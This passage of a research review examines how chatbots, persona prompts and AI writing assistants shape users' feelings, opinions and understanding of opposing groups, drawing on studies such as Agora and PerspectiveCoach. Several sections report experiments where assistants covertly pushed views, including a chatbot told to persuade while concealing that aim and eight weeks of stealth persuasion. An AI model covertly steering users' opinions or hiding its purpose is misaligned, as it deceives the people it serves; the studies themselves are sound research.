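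People's feelings toward those who disagreed with them depended much more on the chatbot's style. On a feeling thermometer, people who had talked to the listening chatbot warmed more toward their opponents than the control group did (d = 0.23), and much more than people who had talked to the blunt one (d = 0.55). The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have left people colder toward their opponents than the control chat about firefighters did. Participants also rated whether their opponents were selfish, intelligent or open-minded. The listening chatbot led to more favorable ratings than both the blunt chatbot and the control chat, by the same amount (d = 0.31), so the blunt chatbot did no visible harm on this measure.

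The listening chatbot also made people more willing to admit that their own knowledge of the issue might be limited (d = 0.26). They were more willing than users of the blunt chatbot to talk to a person who disagreed with them (d = 0.29). Such conversations could broaden their views if they learn what their opponents think. But Hruschka and Appel measured willingness right after the chat and didn't observe participants in real conversations. Participants adopted the chatbot's receptive style while talking to it, but no longer used it when they later replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic.

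The chatbot's manner affected the feelings of people defending their own views in these experiments but not in Zhu's, probably because the adversarial chatbots differed. Hruschka and Appel instructed theirs to avoid any sign of receptiveness, while Zhu's debater ended by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments. Perhaps a chatbot that acknowledges people's arguments can argue hard without making them dislike the other side.

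### The party label and the position

A user may react to a stakeholder persona's label, such as "restaurant owner", or to its position. In ordinary politics the two are hard to separate, because people from the other party usually disagree with you. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to vary party and position independently. Each of 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans picked an issue and wrote their opinion on it. GPT-4.1 then replied as a member of their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them, for up to four exchanges.

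The table shows how the other three groups differed afterwards from people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. All scales run from 0 to 100. The figures in parentheses could easily be due to chance.

| The chatbot's party and position | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward other party | Gap in warmth | Perceived gap between the parties on the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −2.3 | (+0.9) | −3.1 | −4.6 |
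| Other party, agreed | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 | −9.6 |
| Other party, disagreed | (−0.7) | +2.3 | −3.0 | No clear change |

When the chatbot agreed with the user, labeling it as a member of the other party instead of the user's own reduced the gap in warmth between the parties by 5.3 points. That is about 11% of the average gap before the conversation, or 0.18 standard deviations. When the chatbot disagreed, the effect was almost the same size under either label (3.1 and 3.0 points), but it came from different changes in feeling. Users liked their own party less if the chatbot was labeled as a member of it, and liked the other party more if the chatbot had that party's label.

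Kim and colleagues argue that conversations reduce polarization most when they break the expected link between party and opinion. The two surprising combinations, an opponent who agrees and an ally who disagrees, reduced the gap in warmth by 2.7 points more, on average, than the two expected ones, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The agreeing opponent is the best evidence for their argument, because its effects appeared among both Democrats and Republicans and on both economic and other topics. The disagreeing ally had a clear effect on the gap in warmth among Democrats but not among Republicans.

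The results for the disagreeing chatbots are hard to interpret. Only 54% of people noticed that the chatbot mostly disagreed with them when it came from their own party, compared with 63% when it came from the other party. Besides an opposing position, the instructions for disagreeing included a statement that people underestimate how much they agree with the other party and a direction to "change this misperception." The instructions for agreeing contained nothing like this, so part of the effect of disagreement may come from the chatbot's attempts to correct the misperception.

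The agreeing chatbots avoid that problem, but they don't completely isolate the effect of the party label. The model wrote its replies to suit the assigned party, so a Republican persona could defend a Democrat's opinion with different reasons than a Democratic persona would. The chatbots also wrote longer messages when they represented the other party. A strict test would show everyone the same text and change only the label.

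The most worrying result for stakeholder personas is how easily an invented representative changed people's beliefs about a group. The agreeing opponent began with a sentence such as "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you," whatever the user's opinion was. Afterwards, users placed the other party 11 points closer to their own position than the comparison group did. Kim and colleagues didn't check these estimates against party members' actual opinions. Partisans often exaggerate how extreme the other side is, so some users' estimates may have become more accurate, but those of someone with an opinion that almost no Republican shares would have become less so.

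Users didn't seem to trust the persona much, either. When its position was surprising, they rated its accuracy in representing its party below the midpoint of the scale, but their estimates of the party still moved on average. A tool that presents a moderate, agreeable restaurant owner could similarly lead readers to like owners more while understanding them less. This risk is realistic, given how rarely the models in *DOCKET* generated outright objections to a proposed rule.

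Nearly all the differences had disappeared when 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later. One exception was that people who had talked with a disagreeing member of their own party still saw that party as further from their own position. Participants were most satisfied when they talked with an agreeing ally, and rated the other conversations 0.3 to 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale. Given the choice, users would therefore probably pick the ally, much as participants choosing personas for a debate picked more who agreed with them.

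### Feelings, opinions and understanding

Opinions and feelings changed separately in several of these experiments. Kim's participants felt warmer toward the other party but didn't become more moderate on the issue. By contrast, Argyle and colleagues' AI-written arguments moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points but didn't typically make people more willing to see opposing views as reasonable and worthy of respect. Designers can't assume that a chatbot that changes one will also change the other.

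Warmer feelings don't guarantee better democratic attitudes either. In Zhu's experiment, arguing one's own side with the chatbot reduced support for democratic norms compared with writing the matching essay (d = 0.35, p = 0.024). This comparison again depends on the small essay group. Also, 44% of the answers before the task were at the top of the scale, so the measure could detect a fall more easily than a rise. The result is worth following up in larger studies, but it isn't yet a reason to think that these conversations harm democracy. Among people who argued the other side with the chatbot in both sessions, support for these norms rose slightly over the study.

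Understanding is harder to judge because none of these experiments counted the reasons people could give for the other side after the chat. Kim and colleagues came closest by analyzing what participants wrote during the conversation. Participants used the most varied vocabulary, and stayed closest in meaning to the chatbot's messages, when it represented the other party and disagreed with them. They may have been engaging with its arguments, but someone who just repeated the chatbot's points would also score high on closeness of meaning, so that measure can't show whether people broadened their views or anchored on the chatbot's text.

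A Stanford working paper, *Beyond argumentation*, provides more encouraging evidence from two experiments with 5,000 participants. Its chatbot asked users to spell out the arguments for their own position, in a kind of Socratic dialogue, rather than presenting an opposing case. The dialogue moderated extreme positions on gun regulation based on mental health more than writing a reflection alone did. It also did better than a chatbot that only corrected grammar, a useful comparison because those users also had AI help, but not with their reasoning.

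The transcripts suggest that people became more moderate because they considered other perspectives more, not because they argued better. If so, some users can broaden their thinking without a model supplying the content. But people wrote these responses while the chatbot was questioning them, so the transcripts don't show what they could explain without it. In a follow-up a month later, the effects had only partly lasted.

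Hearing the opposing case and writing it would probably broaden people's views in different ways. A supporter of postal voting who hears a chatbot's objections may meet some she didn't know, but she could forget them by the next day. If she writes the objections herself, she may remember them better, but she can use only those she can think of. She could get both benefits by writing the opposing case first and then reading the chatbot's version to see what she missed.

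## Acting or drafting from a stakeholder's position

Someone arguing a restaurant owner's case in a debate can leave out whatever doesn't help the argument, but they can't do that if they have to act out an owner's working day or write a wage policy that owners would accept. University teachers already set tasks like these. The trial in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) included eight classes with stakeholder role-play. In one exercise, students collected the perspectives of several stakeholders, proposed a solution and defended it.

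In some tools a model invents the stakeholder's side, while others start from something a real person wrote or said. This affects what a user can learn about the stakeholder from such a task.

### Making a stakeholder's choices

In Yuan and colleagues' game, GPT-4o invented nearly all the situations that players faced at work or at home. It suggested about three responses to each, though players could also type their own, and then described what happened next. One player's day as a caregiver began with cooking breakfast while a three-year-old cried and ended with a partner's complaint about the late return home.

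Each occupation had 25 players, who rated it on a seven-point scale before and after the game.

| Occupation | Familiarity with the job | Familiarity with its stress and risks | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 2.7 → 4.4 | 2.8 → 4.4 | 2.4 → 3.9 |
| Caregiver | 2.2 → 3.7 | 2.4 → 3.8 | 2.8 → 3.8 |
| Police officer | 3.1 → 4.4 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 5.0 → 5.2 |
| Firefighter | 2.6 → 4.2 | 3.9 → 4.5 | 4.2 → 4.8 |

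Players felt they knew all four jobs better. They also valued janitors and caregivers more. The increases for police officers and firefighters were smaller and could be due to chance. Some of the 15 players interviewed described what they had learned. One had thought janitors just sweep and clean, but now realized they also solve problems on the spot and deal with pedestrians.

The study had no control group, so its results may simply reflect players noticing what the researchers hoped for. The police prompt included a sample closing message with the hope that the experience "has fostered greater empathy for the profession", and players filled in the second questionnaire after the game.

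The table also can't show whether what players learned was true, because nobody tested them on facts about the jobs. Yuan and colleagues had 16 workers, four from each occupation, try the game and rate how closely it resembled their own work. The average rating for each occupation was between 5.25 and 6.25 out of 7. One police officer pointed out that traffic police, not regular officers, issue parking fines in China, and the researchers corrected the prompt. This is a better check than most persona tools get, but GPT-4o wrote a new story for every player, so the workers didn't see the stories other players got.

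In the published transcript of the caregiver's day, the player asked for overtime pay twice, and the employer agreed both times. The game may have been unrealistic here, since many real caregivers may not dare to ask. Similarly, a participant who played a police officer chose to celebrate a child's birthday instead of staying on duty, but thought a real officer might not have that choice. Letting players decide makes the game engaging, but it can hide how little choice some workers have.

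Some participants also worried that the stories could reinforce stereotypes. One who had played a firefighter said that dwelling on the danger might increase empathy but also put people off joining the profession. The questionnaires had no questions about stereotypes, so it isn't clear whether players' own stereotypes became stronger or how many shared the concern.

A more ambitious design lets the user move between roles in one simulated dispute. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes HoPeS, a prototype about land-use policy. The user can take over any of seven roles, including an environmental group, a farmers' association and a high-level institution that sets the budget, and language models play the rest. A separate computer model calculates how each decision affects meat production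 and protected land. Between roles, a chatbot asks the user what they learned and how they might use it in the next role.

The paper reports an illustrative run with a single user, who first watched the simulation and then played the researcher whose reports informed everyone else. In the last phase, the user recommended giving 70% of the budget to agriculture. The environmental group objected, and the institution gave agriculture 45%. The user was frustrated and wanted to try again with a different framing, such as stressing the consequences of ignoring the advice.

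Zeng and colleagues compare this to the way real policymakers often depart from scientific advice. But the user also reported that the institution sometimes "seemed unable to grasp the key point" of the reports. If the model processed the reports poorly, the user may have mistaken a software problem for politics. The role was also fairly close to the user's own background, since the researchers had picked someone who knew about land-use governance and was interested in evidence-based policy. The run had one user, no comparison and no test of understanding, so it shows that the software works but not that it broadens anyone's view.

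### Restating what a real person wrote

A tool can avoid inventing experiences by starting from a real one. *PerspectiveCoach* (Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman, 2026) gave 18 front-end software developers a real user's post about the online harassment of Muslim women during Eid in 2021. The developers imagined working for a large social media platform and restated the user's experience in their own words over five rounds. A chatbot built on GPT-4 commented on each attempt. It was instructed to discourage copying and to point out any blame or moral judgment the developer had added.

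Developers gave an average rating of 4.74 out of 5 to the statement that the tool helped them better consider alternative perspectives, and nobody gave less than 4. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that participants on the recruitment platform get paid only if the researchers approve their work, which may encourage flattering answers.

The restatements are more informative. The researchers compared them with the original post on four measures of text similarity, three based on wording and one on meaning. On the measure of meaning, developers' best attempts scored 6.4% higher on average than their first, but their final attempts scored 10.8% lower than their first. The first comparison is biased in the tool's favor, because the best of five attempts will usually beat the first even if people vary at random and learn nothing. The second is biased against the tool, because once the chatbot judged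 that a developer had understood the post, it moved on to the developer's own role and possible design changes, so the final text was often no longer a restatement. A comparison group that rewrote the post five times without feedback would have made the results much easier to interpret.

For comparison, Olson and colleagues studied four pairs of people from their own research community. Each person described a problem they had experienced with software, such as a data breach, and their partner restated it. These first restatements were closer to the originals than the developers' on all four measures (0.59 compared with 0.55 for meaning). But the pairs were different people with different stories, so the gap doesn't show that a human partner works better.

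More importantly, four of the eight people then asked their partner to revise the restatement. One of those four restatements had scored above the median on every similarity measure, so a text can resemble someone's account and still miss what mattered to them. The chatbot study used GPT-4 to judge when a developer had understood the post's author, who never saw the restatements.

### Drafting a policy for 90 interviewees

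Unlike a restatement, which has to be faithful to one person, a policy has to work for many people who disagree. In *Agora*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built a tool for practicing this kind of policymaking. They first had an AI interviewer talk with 90 people in the US who had at least a year of work experience, aiming for a mix of liberals, moderates and conservatives. The interviewer asked about their lives, then about their experiences with and opinions on the minimum wage and companies hiring domestic applicants before foreign ones.

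A user who wants to write a minimum wage policy then goes through these steps:

1. She writes a proposal, such as raising the minimum wage to $20.
2. For each interviewee, GPT-4.1 reads the transcript and predicts support for the proposal from 0 to 100. The screen shows the interviewees as avatars, ordered by predicted support.
3. She clicks on an avatar and hears about a minute of that person's recorded voice, which GPT-4.1 has assembled from several parts of the interview. A short written summary goes with it.
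4. She revises the proposal, and the model produces new predictions and new selections of clips.

Fulay and colleagues randomly assigned 44 university students to the full version of the tool or to a control version. Students in the control group wrote policies and saw how predicted support changed, but they couldn't open the avatars to hear or read anyone's reasons. Each student worked on both topics. The task took about 30 to 45 minutes and paid $10, with a $50 bonus for the proposals that got the most support.

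Both groups had the same task, incentive and numerical feedback, so the difference between them should come from access to the individual profiles. The comparison can't show which part of a profile mattered, or whether a model's invented account of a worker would have been as effective.

| Measure | Full version | Support scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding of others (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.72 |
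| Policy acknowledges competing concerns (0–1) | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Policy is specific (0–3) | 1.68 | 1.57 |
| Policy gives reasons (0–2) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Overall quality of the policy (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant, though the one in overall quality comes close (p = 0.053).

The difference in self-rated understanding is large (d = 0.82), but it is partly a result of the questions used. One asked whether students understood why their proposals received more or less support, and another whether they understood how the interviewees' opinions and experiences informed their responses. The control group's screens didn't show this information, so those students could only guess. Self-rated understanding was also the only one of at least five self-report scales with a significant difference (p = 0.032), and one significant result among that many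 scales can easily occur by chance.

### Scoring the policies

The policies are better evidence, because they show what students did with the information. Claude Opus 4.6 scored every version a student wrote, and the researchers averaged the scores for each student. A policy got the point for acknowledging competing concerns if it mentioned or accommodated them, for example with a stipend for small businesses that can't afford the higher wage. The overall score combines this with the other ratings:

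quality = validity × (specificity ÷ 3 + justification ÷ 2 + acknowledgment) ÷ 3

Validity is 1 for a real policy statement and 0 for nonsense. "Raise the minimum wage to $15" is valid and scores 2 for specificity and 0 for the rest, so its quality is (2/3 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.22. Adding a single clause about the stipend raises this to at least (2/3 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.56. Acknowledgment accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.11-point gap between the groups, so the full version mostly led students to write other people's concerns into their policies and did little else to improve them.

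That result depends on the model's judgment. Two people scored 12 statements for acknowledgment, and Claude's scores agreed well with theirs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But that is a small sample, and the researchers had already used the same statements to refine the scoring instructions. The result also depends on the choice of criteria. A shorter conference version of the paper used different criteria, which people hadn't yet checked, and reported that the full version made policies clearer, more coherent and more specific. Under the later criteria, the difference in specificity was small and could easily be due to chance.

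Predicted support rose from near 50% to roughly 70–75% in both groups, even though the control group didn't know anyone's reasons. One control participant described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" of a statement to make it sound neutral. The bonus rewarded this as much as a real compromise, so designers who want users to think about stakeholders shouldn't score users' statements on predicted support alone.

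Interviews with 12 students suggest that some in the full version encountered new considerations. One had thought that opposing racism conflicted with giving local communities priority in hiring, but realized from the recordings that people could want both. "I had never heard that argument before," the student said. Another learned that some states set a higher minimum wage than the federal one. Several found the hiring topic less familiar, and one reported learning more from it. Yet students in both groups wrote weaker policies on hiring than on the minimum wage. They may have been tired, since they always did the hiring task second, but students may also learn a lot about an issue before they can write a good policy on it.

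Students could listen to the clips while they wrote their policies, so the policies don't show what students could explain later. Before and after the task, students also listed as many benefits and drawbacks of each policy as they could. A larger increase with the full version than with the control would have been direct evidence of broadening, but the paper's results don't include these lists.

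### Real words and predicted reactions

Agora seems to offer perspective-getting, since its users hear real workers describe their own lives, but users can't ask about anything the recordings leave out. One student said that with the recordings "you are talking to a person and not an opinion," though the student was only listening to answers that an AI interviewer had collected beforehand. Asking people had an advantage over imagining their views because it got answers to the questions that mattered. Each Agora user was trying to work out what the workers thought of her proposal, and the interviewees never answered that question.

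| What the user gets | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Accounts of a worker's experiences and opinions | The worker, in an earlier interview |
| The choice and order of the clips | GPT-4.1 |
| The written summary | A language model |
| Support for the user's proposal | GPT-4.1's prediction |

The predictions have been checked only against the interviewees' votes on two proposals, a $30 minimum wage and priority for domestic applicants. The interviewees voted before their interviews, and GPT-4.1's predictions matched their votes 82% of the time on average. (The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Agora* project page gives 85%.) How impressive this is depends on how divided the interviewees were, which the paper doesn't report. If 75% of them had opposed a $30 minimum wage, a program that predicted opposition from everyone would have been right 75% of the time.

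The interviews also covered the same two topics, so the model could often find a person's opinion in the transcript rather than infer it. The transcripts were less informative about students' own proposals, such as $18 with a subsidy for small firms. Nobody asked the interviewees about these proposals, so we don't know whether the avatars moved after each revision as the interviewees would have. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and complained that the model "acted like it never existed." Real owners might have reacted the same way, or the model might have overlooked the change.

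A prediction error also affects how the recordings are selected and arranged. GPT-4.1 looks for clips that support the stance it predicted, and can reorder them to tell a better story. Suppose a worker said that a higher wage might hurt the shops in her town, but that she would vote for it anyway. If the model predicts that she would oppose the proposal, it will probably pick the remark about the shops and leave out the rest. The user then hears a real person apparently arguing for a position she doesn't hold. This could mislead users more than an invented persona would, because they have good reason to believe a real voice.

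A smaller problem is that the prompt tells the model to return a score of 0 if a proposal has nothing to do with the transcript, but 0 also means total disagreement. Someone who never discussed the subject would appear to be among the proposal's strongest opponents. This shouldn't happen often with the minimum wage, which every interview covered, but it could if a designer reused the recordings for other topics.

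Agora therefore gives its users second-hand perspective-getting about workers' experiences and general opinions, and a model's guess about how those workers would react to anything new. This is still better than a persona prompt, which might invent a cousin who lost shifts at a biodiesel plant. A user who hears an Agora interviewee talk about struggling in a rural area has learned something about a real person, even if the model is wrong about how that person would vote.

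Designers could label the recordings as testimony and the support scores as predictions, and link each clip to the full interview. They could also ask the interviewees to vote on the most popular proposals and say whether the clips represent them fairly. Fulay and colleagues suggest asking for this kind of feedback. Researchers could test whether the real voices justify conducting 90 interviews by comparing what users can explain after receiving the recordings, transcripts of the same clips, or model-written accounts based on the interviewees' demographic details.

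## When the model's text anchors the user

Users' views can move toward what a model wrote, whatever the task. Suppose a supporter of the minimum wage rise reads a generated paragraph from a restaurant owner, and her support drops from 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale. She may have anchored on the paragraph, been persuaded by its argument about cut shifts, or learned something true, such as how little profit many small restaurants make. The rating doesn't show which of these happened, or whether she can now explain more of the issue.

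### Anchoring, persuasion and learning

To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary the text or test what people know afterwards.

| Reason for the shift | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Anchoring on the text | People shift even if the text gives no reasons, and shift less if they write down their own view first |
| Persuasion by its arguments | Strong arguments shift people more than weak ones, whichever side they support |
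| Learning something true | People answer factual questions more accurately, and give up claims that turn out to be false |

The explanations can overlap. The owner's paragraph could mislead by leaving out opposing evidence, even if every sentence in it is true. A test of learning should therefore also cover relevant facts that the text omitted.

People sometimes follow a model that gives no reasons. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer without any argument for it. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the algorithm's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% of those where it matched. Deferring may have been sensible, because participants believed that the algorithm had been trained for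 the task. People have less reason to defer to a model on a policy question, such as whether the minimum wage should rise.

### Writing with a biased assistant

The best evidence that a model's text can shift people's views without their noticing comes from writing assistants. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. Two other groups saw suggestions from GPT-3, now a very old model, whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. A hidden prompt made the model argue that social media is good for society when assisting one group and bad when assisting the other. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey.

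| Assistant's position | Sentences arguing that social media is good | People who said in the survey that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good for society | 45% | 45% |
| No assistant | 28% | 35% |
| Bad for society | 18% | 26% |

The shifts in the survey were small (d = 0.22 toward the favorable assistant and 0.19 toward the critical one), and those in the posts were larger (about 0.5). Since the assistants moved people in opposite directions, the two groups can't both have been approaching the truth about social media overall, though some people may have learned true facts that favored one side.

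Laziness doesn't fully explain the assistant's influence on the posts either. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the assistant still affected the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on the task. Jakesch and colleagues also doubt that arguments alone explain the influence, because they would expect arguments to change opinions gradually, but the posts differed from the first sentence. That early difference is weak evidence against persuasion, since a convincing suggestion could affect the sentence in which it appears.

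Some of the same researchers, including Cornell information scientist Mor Naaman, tested this further in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 participants in the first of two experiments wrote about standardized testing in education. One group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored testing, another read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and a control group had no help. People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the control group did.

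The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list, which suggests that the content of the arguments isn't the whole explanation. But the timing also differed. A writer can skim a list and forget it, while the assistant offers suggestions just when she needs her next sentence. The stronger effect could therefore come from anchoring or from better-timed persuasion.

About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. They weren't a random group, because they chose to reject the suggestions, but that probably doesn't explain their shift. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started further from the assistant's position than average, which would have made their shift look smaller than it was.

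The second experiment, with 1,097 participants, measured opinions weeks before the task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased GPT-4 assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its position, while the control group didn't. Neither experiment tested whether the shift lasted.

### How ignored suggestions could work

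A suggestion can influence what a writer says even if they reject it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions with a biased assistant on the same social media question. Many hadn't finished thinking of their own ideas when a suggestion appeared. They started deciding whether they agreed with it instead, and often developed the suggested topic. They still felt in full control because they could edit everything.

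The researchers also analyzed 1,291 writing sessions. A topic was much more likely to appear in an essay if it had appeared in the suggestions, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that writers had accepted directly. Part of this link may exist because the model continued what people had already typed and could have picked up topics from them.

This kind of anchoring affects which topics a person considers more than which position she takes. If an assistant suggests a sentence about lost jobs, a supporter of the wage rise might reject it and write a paragraph on why jobs are safe. Her opinion hasn't changed, but she has spent her time on the model's topic and may never get to child poverty. A study that measured only her rating would find no influence.

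Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 study, told Dolan that it can't establish how the suggestions change attitudes. People might adjust their opinions to match what they wrote, or infer their opinions from it. The suggestions might also make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. Only the last explanation would clearly apply to someone who wrote the post she would have written anyway.

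### Warnings and disclosed instructions

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. A warning doesn't help much if users see nothing wrong with the assistant's suggestions, and roughly three-quarters of those who had the assistant called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

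In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with GPT-5.6-terra, which argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Participants saw different information about the chatbot, and more specific information worked better.

| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
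| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions to persuade and to conceal this aim | 6.3 |

The plain label probably failed because at least 98% of people knew they had talked to an AI even without it. Those who saw the instructions reported arguing back more in their minds and felt more manipulated.

Anchoring alone doesn't obviously explain why the text's purpose would matter so much. The smaller shift fits persuasion better, because people have reason to discount arguments from someone who selected them to win. It could also fit learning, since a careful reader gives less weight to facts from a one-sided source. Any of the three could account for the remaining 6.3 points.

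The two studies differ too much to show that showing users a writing assistant's instructions would protect them from its influence. A person in a chat expects arguments and can answer them, while a writer is busy with her own text. Designers of stakeholder tools could still test the effect of showing readers the persona prompt, such as an instruction to argue against the wage rise as a restaurant owner. They should check that readers don't then dismiss the owner's good reasons along with the bad ones, because a smaller shift in their views is an improvement only if they can still explain the owner's case.

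### Influence outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, the task made people engage with the issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot mostly for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against their opinion on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. That group's attitudes shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations relative to people with an unmodified assistant. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study shifted a different group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

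Part of the reason is that basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the first group. If these people didn't shift at all, the others shifted by about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.60), still far less than 0.36. A passing remark has much less effect than a conversation about the issue. Using a stakeholder tool is more like having such a conversation, because people open it to think about a particular policy. The results for ordinary assistants are therefore only mildly reassuring about such tools.

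In some chats, it is mostly the user who influences the model. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) assigned 266 people to read a statement by a model or to debate a chatbot on one of 50 controversial topics. Participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved substantially toward theirs. A chatbot playing a restaurant owner who opposes the wage rise could similarly soften its position as a supporter argues with it. The supporter would keep her own view and get a false idea of how easily owners change theirs.

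### Moderation without broadening

Persuasion can also move people toward the center. In the first of Walter's two experiments, 811 people rated US support for Ukraine on a seven-point scale, where the midpoint meant keeping support at its current level. Walter excluded anyone who started there. One chatbot was meant to move people toward the midpoint, while the control chatbot was meant to validate their opinions and make them more confident.

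After conversations of up to six minutes, people who talked to the persuasive chatbot ended up 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control group, who talked to the validating chatbot (d ≈ 0.42). Probably little of this difference came from the validating chatbot making its users more extreme, because the gap between liberals and conservatives in that group stayed the same. Among people who talked to the persuasive chatbot, the gap fell from 1.86 to 1.58 points.

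A month later, about 70% of the participants answered another survey, which Walter had designed to look unrelated. The effect was still statistically significant. This makes simple anchoring a less likely explanation, since people probably no longer had the chatbot's wording in mind, but it doesn't distinguish persuasion from learning.

Walter's second experiment, on immigration, provides some evidence about learning. People who said they had learned more, and who trusted the source more, moved further toward the middle. But these are correlations between self-reports and opinion change, and nobody tested participants' knowledge. In another of Walter's analyses, people who reported more learning ended up further from the middle. Walter had fact-checked the arguments, but the chatbot in the Ukraine experiment used one set to moderate conservatives and another to moderate liberals, so both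 sides could have learned true things from a one-sided selection.

On a scale like this, polarization falls whenever people move toward the middle, whatever their reason. Suppose four people rate support for Ukraine 1, 2, 6 and 7, and each moves one point inward because a chatbot called the current level a sensible compromise. Their average distance from the midpoint falls from 2.5 to 1.5. All four may now be able to give the same new reason for their view and still not know why people at the other end disagree. If a different chatbot moved all four to 7, the gap between the two sides would disappear, again without either side necessarily understanding the other any better.

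Some of the immigration results come close to this. People who only read a list of arguments for and against reducing immigration moved toward the middle, but then rated their understanding of people who disagreed with them lower than before. Part of the movement may be noise, because nobody started at the midpoint and the experiment had no untreated group. In the Ukraine experiment, by contrast, users of the persuasive chatbot reported more understanding than the control group. So moderation and understanding can rise together, but researchers have to measure both.

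### Speaking as a partisan

A persona prompt could make a text more persuasive by making it sound as if it came from someone on the reader's side. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 4,955 US Democrats and Republicans in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. GPT-4 wrote messages for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. Some messages used the language of Democrats or Republicans without naming the party, and others were written without role-play.

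Overall, messages in the style of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than those in the other party's style or those without role-play, and the average differences were all below two points on a 100-point scale. In two clear exceptions, using the reader's own party's style rather than the other party's made messages about 4.3 points more persuasive when they argued that elections are rigged, and about 3.7 points more persuasive when they argued against vaccine mandates.

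Participants identified the intended party only 46% of the time, so the role-play may have been too weak to have an effect. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a tool prints "restaurant owner" above the text. The chatbots in Kim and colleagues' experiment did state their party, and that changed how people felt about the parties.

Even without role-play, GPT-4 wrote messages that were more persuasive overall than those of professional political consultants. Removing personas because they seem manipulative would therefore probably leave most of the influence in place, and might reduce the variety that assigned occupations add to a model's opinions.

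### Variety across users

A shift that hardly matters for one person can matter more when millions use the same model. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that models reduce variety in language, perspectives and reasoning. They argue that people's surroundings normally help determine which memories and ideas come to mind. A model that gives millions of people similar suggestions may therefore lead them to think of similar ideas.

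The reviewed evidence is strongest for writing style, which has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific articles. Much of the evidence on perspectives concerns what models write. For example, they tend to miss the disagreement within a group. This doesn't show that readers' opinions become more alike.

Experiments with people have mixed results, and most of them concern creative work:

- In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, the variety of each person's ideas fell from round to round when a model helped, and held steady when it didn't.
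- In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people who saw many AI-generated ideas produced a more varied pool of ideas than people who saw none.
- In Padmakumar and He's study of argumentative essays, according to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), how similar the essays became depended on how varied the model's suggestions were.

AI assistance therefore doesn't always make a group's work more uniform. The result seems to depend on whether people get varied material and on how they use it.

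Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied whole networks, using an audit of models and a simulation rather than an experiment on people. In the audit, they told nine language models to improve social media posts while preserving their meaning, but the models still tended to push the posts in particular directions. Gemma 3, for example, made posts about feminism more favorable to it on average.

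The simulation is based on a mathematical model in which opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). People keep some loyalty to their starting opinion and otherwise follow what others post, but an AI edits those posts. If everyone listens equally to everyone, the model becomes:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion

edited opinion = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

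Here λ is a person's stubbornness, ν is the position the AI treats as neutral, and a lower m means heavier editing. Suppose a group has an average opinion of 0.5, with λ = 0.2, m = 0.8 and ν = 0.8. The AI's first edits move the average from 0.50 to 0.56. People then move toward the edited posts, and the AI edits their new posts in turn. The average settles at about 0.63, a total shift of 0.13, compared with 0.06 from the first edits alone.

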